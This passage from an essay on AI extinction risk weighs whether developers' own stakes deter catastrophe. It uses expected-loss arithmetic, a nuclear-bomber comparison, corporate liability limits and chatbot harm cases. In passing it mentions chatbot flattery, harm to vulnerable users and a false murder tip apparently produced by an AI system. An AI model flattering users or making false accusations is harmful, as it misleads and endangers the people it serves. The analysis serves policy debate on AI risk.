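The optimist can accept that Meta was neglectful and still expect developers to avoid catastrophe, because a large enough disaster would also harm them. Carlsmith credits this point to Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance. On this view, private and social stakes differ for flattery but converge as the harm approaches extinction.

A technology can be worth using and still terrible for the world only if it offers its users large benefits at little risk to themselves, while creating large risks for others that don't shrink quickly as engineers improve it. Most products fail at least one of these conditions, but nuclear weapons meet them unusually well. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers armed with nuclear weapons in the air even after several had crashed, because it wanted to be able to retaliate. It ended the flights after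 a crash in Greenland in 1968. Optimists can point out that the flights ended and that no accident caused a nuclear explosion, while pessimists can point out that the United States tolerated repeated, visible accidents because of a rival, and that Greenlanders bore some of the risk without having a say.

Rohin Shah thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, because a country that fires one is not hurt unless somebody retaliates. A developer that releases an AI system capable of killing everyone is itself in danger. That removes one reason to race, but the developer would still bear only part of the harm.

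AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far or call off the project. He thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future more than his career, but less than ten times as much, so the risk matters less to him than a tenth of his career. Calling off the project would damage his career badly, so he deploys the model.

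The gap between private and social stakes is clearer in dollars. If each death counts as a loss of $5 million, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $400 trillion. The developer's chief executive bears $50,000 of it. Even if he values his own survival and his family's at $1 billion, his expected loss is $10 million, and a successful release might earn him more than that. Competition further weakens his reason to stop. If he is 90% sure that a rival will soon release something just as dangerous, calling off the project removes only a tenth of the risk, so going ahead adds $1 million to his expected loss.

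The optimist's argument holds up better when the risk is larger and more certain. At a 50% chance of extinction, the same executive expects to lose $500 million by releasing the model, and hardly anyone would want to release it. Private and social stakes are then close enough to deter a developer that *knows* its system will probably kill everyone. The deterrent is much weaker if the developer believes the chance is 1%, and the people who build a system may be more optimistic than everyone else.

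In disasters short of extinction, even a very rich developer can be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it causes. A developer with $0.5 trillion in assets would bear at most 10% of the financial loss from a $5 trillion disaster, and at most 1% from a $50 trillion one. If a release has a 1% chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, society's expected loss is $50 billion but the company's is at most $5 billion, so the release looks worthwhile to the company if it would earn $6 billion. The company's owners and staff might also be hurt personally, but a disaster of that size can leave most of them unharmed.

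Lawmakers could lower the company's share further. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits against developers over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A developer would qualify only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Those conditions might prevent some disasters. But the bill would also reduce what a developer pays when it is careless but not reckless, and OpenAI backed it while optimists were relying on developers to fear such losses.

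### What each side can infer from the chatbot cases

Pessimists can fairly conclude that developers have let serious harm to strangers and vulnerable users continue after their own staff warned them. This is a bad sign for how developers would handle the risk of a disaster that would kill thousands of people but leave the company's leaders unhurt. It is much weaker evidence about how they would handle the risk of extinction, which would kill the leaders too. Meta's conduct would be expected if developers accept any danger to keep up with rivals, but also if they neglect other people and protect themselves, so it gives no reason to prefer the first explanation.

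Optimists can fairly conclude that developers can repair a popular product before a law forces them to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and that pressure can change their behaviour within months. But the same process may not prevent a catastrophe. Most of the pressure on chatbot companies came from bereaved parents, reporters and courts after people had been hurt, which would be too late if the disaster were irreversible.

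A developer's response to a near miss is better evidence for this dispute, because the developer has to act on what could have happened. For example, Anthropic reacted strongly to the false murder tip, which did almost no harm, though it had begun searching for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a serious one of its own.
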